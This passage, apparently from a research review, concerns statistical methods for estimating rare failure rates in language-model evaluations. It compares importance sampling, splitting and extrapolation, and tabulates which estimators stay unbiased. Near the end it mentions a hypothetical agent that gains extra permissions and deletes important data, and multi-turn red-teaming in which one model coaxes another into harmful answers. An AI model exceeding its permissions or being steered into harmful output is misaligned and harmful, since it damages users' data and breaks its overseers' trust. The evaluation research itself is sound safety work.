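- Truncated sampling can remove part of the event. If the proposal uses top-p sampling and the target model doesn't, the proposal can't produce any response that contains an excluded token. Suppose truncation keeps 99% of the probability at each step. Only about 5% of the target model's 300-token responses contain no excluded token, so the estimate could be about 20 times too low. Rivera and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9 for most of their target models, so there the weights would need the truncated probabilities in the numerator as well.
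- Leaving out reasoning tokens gives the wrong weight, as in the example where 0.0009 became 0.45. A provider that hides the reasoning therefore rules out importance sampling over responses, though not plain sampling or splitting between turns.
- Clipping replaces every weight above a cap with the cap, which can only lower the estimate. In the earlier example with two paths to a strike, a cap of 1 would lower the average estimate from 0.00001 to 0.0000091. If the target model mostly took the neglected path, the average would be 0.0000011.
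- Self-normalised weights divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples. The result is a ratio of two noisy sums, so it is only consistent, like the Markov chain estimates. The proposal must also cover every response that the target model can produce, and not only the event.
- Tuning a proposal on some samples and then estimating from the same ones as if the tuned proposal had produced them is biased, because it didn't. The evaluator should draw fresh samples or weight each batch by the proposal that actually produced it, as Corso and colleagues do.
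- Sampling until the first event appears and then reporting one divided by the number of runs gives an estimate that is too high. On average it is 6.9 times too high for a true rate of 0.001 and 11.5 times too high for 0.00001. Ending a single run at its first nuclear use is fine, because the event has already occurred. If the evaluator has to stop early, waiting for k events (at least two) in n runs and reporting (k − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased.
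- Discarding answers that the program can't parse gives the rate among parsed answers. If 2% of turns fail and each failure removes the whole game, a quarter of 14-turn games disappear, and they may well be the most chaotic ones.

Asking the model again after a formatting error also biases the importance sampling estimate, unless the weight includes the failed attempts. Suppose the target model formats 98% of its responses correctly and the steered model only 70%. If the weight includes only the successful attempts, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.4 per turn, or about 110 over 14 turns.

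Splitting has a similar tuning problem, because many programs choose each level from the same samples they use to estimate how many pass it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, note that this produces a bias proportional to 1/N for N samples per level. Parulekar and Liu choose their levels this way. Fixing the levels in advance avoids the problem, but the evaluator then has to guess where to put them.

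### Which estimators stay unbiased

Other methods measure the rate where the event is common and extrapolate to where it is rare. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix a model with a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at several mixtures, and extend the trend back to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, take a model before and after safety training and reverse the change in its token log-probabilities until failures are frequent. They need labelled responses at only one strength of reversal, because they estimate the slope of the log failure rate from the failures themselves, by averaging how fast each failure's log-probability changes with that strength.

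Extrapolation is biased unless the trend is a straight line, and even then a noisy slope adds some bias. But a biased estimate can be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. Reichherzer and colleagues tested 41 rates on versions of Qwen3-8B that wrote short pieces of code, and 37 of their extrapolated estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts. They also computed importance sampling estimates from the same responses. In one task with a true rate of about 0.00012, the reversed model never wrote the faulty programs that the target model wrote. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the true rate, while extrapolation was 31% too high. When they repeated the task with a version of the model saved earlier in training, the reversed model did produce most of the target's failures. Importance sampling was then 32% too high, while extrapolation gave five times the true rate.

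Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of many scenarios from the highest observed rates, which also gives a biased estimate. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the forecast is typically too high, but it can be too low when the test set misses a rare and dangerous kind of input. Only 34% of forecasts in Jones and colleagues' own tests were too low, which is consistent with an upward bias.

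The table assumes a fixed number of runs and treats the judge's verdict as the event, so "unbiased" means unbiased for the rate of positive verdicts. Entries marked unbiased stay unbiased if the scenarios are also drawn from a proposal, as long as that proposal meets the support condition too.

| Estimator | Menu answer | Free text | Reasoning, then answer | Many turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased | Unbiased |
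| Likelihood read straight after the prompt | Exact if the event is the bare letter | Biased low, since it covers only listed wordings | Biased, since it skips the reasoning | Biased, since it skips later turns |
| Likelihood averaged over sampled text | Same as reading it directly | Unbiased if the event is the appearance of one token | Unbiased if read after every rationale | Unbiased if only first use counts |
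| Importance sampling, fixed proposal | Unbiased if the support condition holds | Unbiased if the support condition holds | Unbiased if the weight also includes the reasoning | Unbiased if the weight includes all altered turns up to the event |
| Importance sampling, clipped weights | Biased low | Biased low | Biased low | Biased low |
| Importance sampling, self-normalised | Only consistent | Only consistent | Only consistent | Only consistent |
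| Markov chain on a tilted distribution | Only consistent | Only consistent | Only consistent | Only consistent |
| Splitting with shared weights | Unbiased, but there is nothing to split | Unbiased | Unbiased if copies keep the partial reasoning | Unbiased if copies keep the full state |
| Splitting with adaptive levels and refreshed copies | Only consistent | Only consistent | Only consistent | Only consistent |
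| Extrapolation from common events | Biased | Biased | Biased | Biased |

### Tests on multi-turn agents

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published test of importance sampling or splitting on complete runs of a multi-turn language-model agent. Yang and colleagues motivate their method with agents, such as one that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data, but they tested it on texts of at most 50 tokens. The experiments in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and those of Reichherzer and colleagues also used single responses.

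SCARCE comes closest. Wang and colleagues recorded 20-turn conversations in which one model tried to talk another, Llama-3.1-8B, into giving harmful answers. Their data cover 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. They used splitting to estimate the rate of harmful answers on individual turns. The estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were uncertain by about 28%.

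This is weak evidence about rare events in long simulations. The attacks succeeded on 5% to 25% of recorded turns, which is often enough to measure by counting. The rates became small only because the researchers multiplied them by an assumed share of malicious users, such as one in 1,000. The method estimated the rate on a given turn, not the probability that a whole conversation contains a failure. It guarantees with 95% confidence that the estimate is no more than 20 times the probability it targets, but it doesn't limit how far the estimate could fall below that probability. An underestimate is the more dangerous error for nuclear use.

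Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting to closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but again to single responses. They generate each prompt from a short list of random numbers, so a program can vary the prompt by adjusting the numbers slightly. They estimate how often the models give extremely long or repetitive answers, and warn that the rates apply to their artificial prompts, not to real use. They also describe a deployment simulation by OpenAI that measures behaviour in realistic conversations. It relies on direct sampling, so it loses precision when the behaviour is rare.

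A first test on a crisis game could use a moderately rare event. If an open-weight model used nuclear weapons in one game in 1,000, plain sampling of 100,000 games would give a reference rate accurate to about 10%. For 14-turn games, that would take up to 1.4 million responses from the target model, about four times as many as Jensen and colleagues collected for their benchmark.
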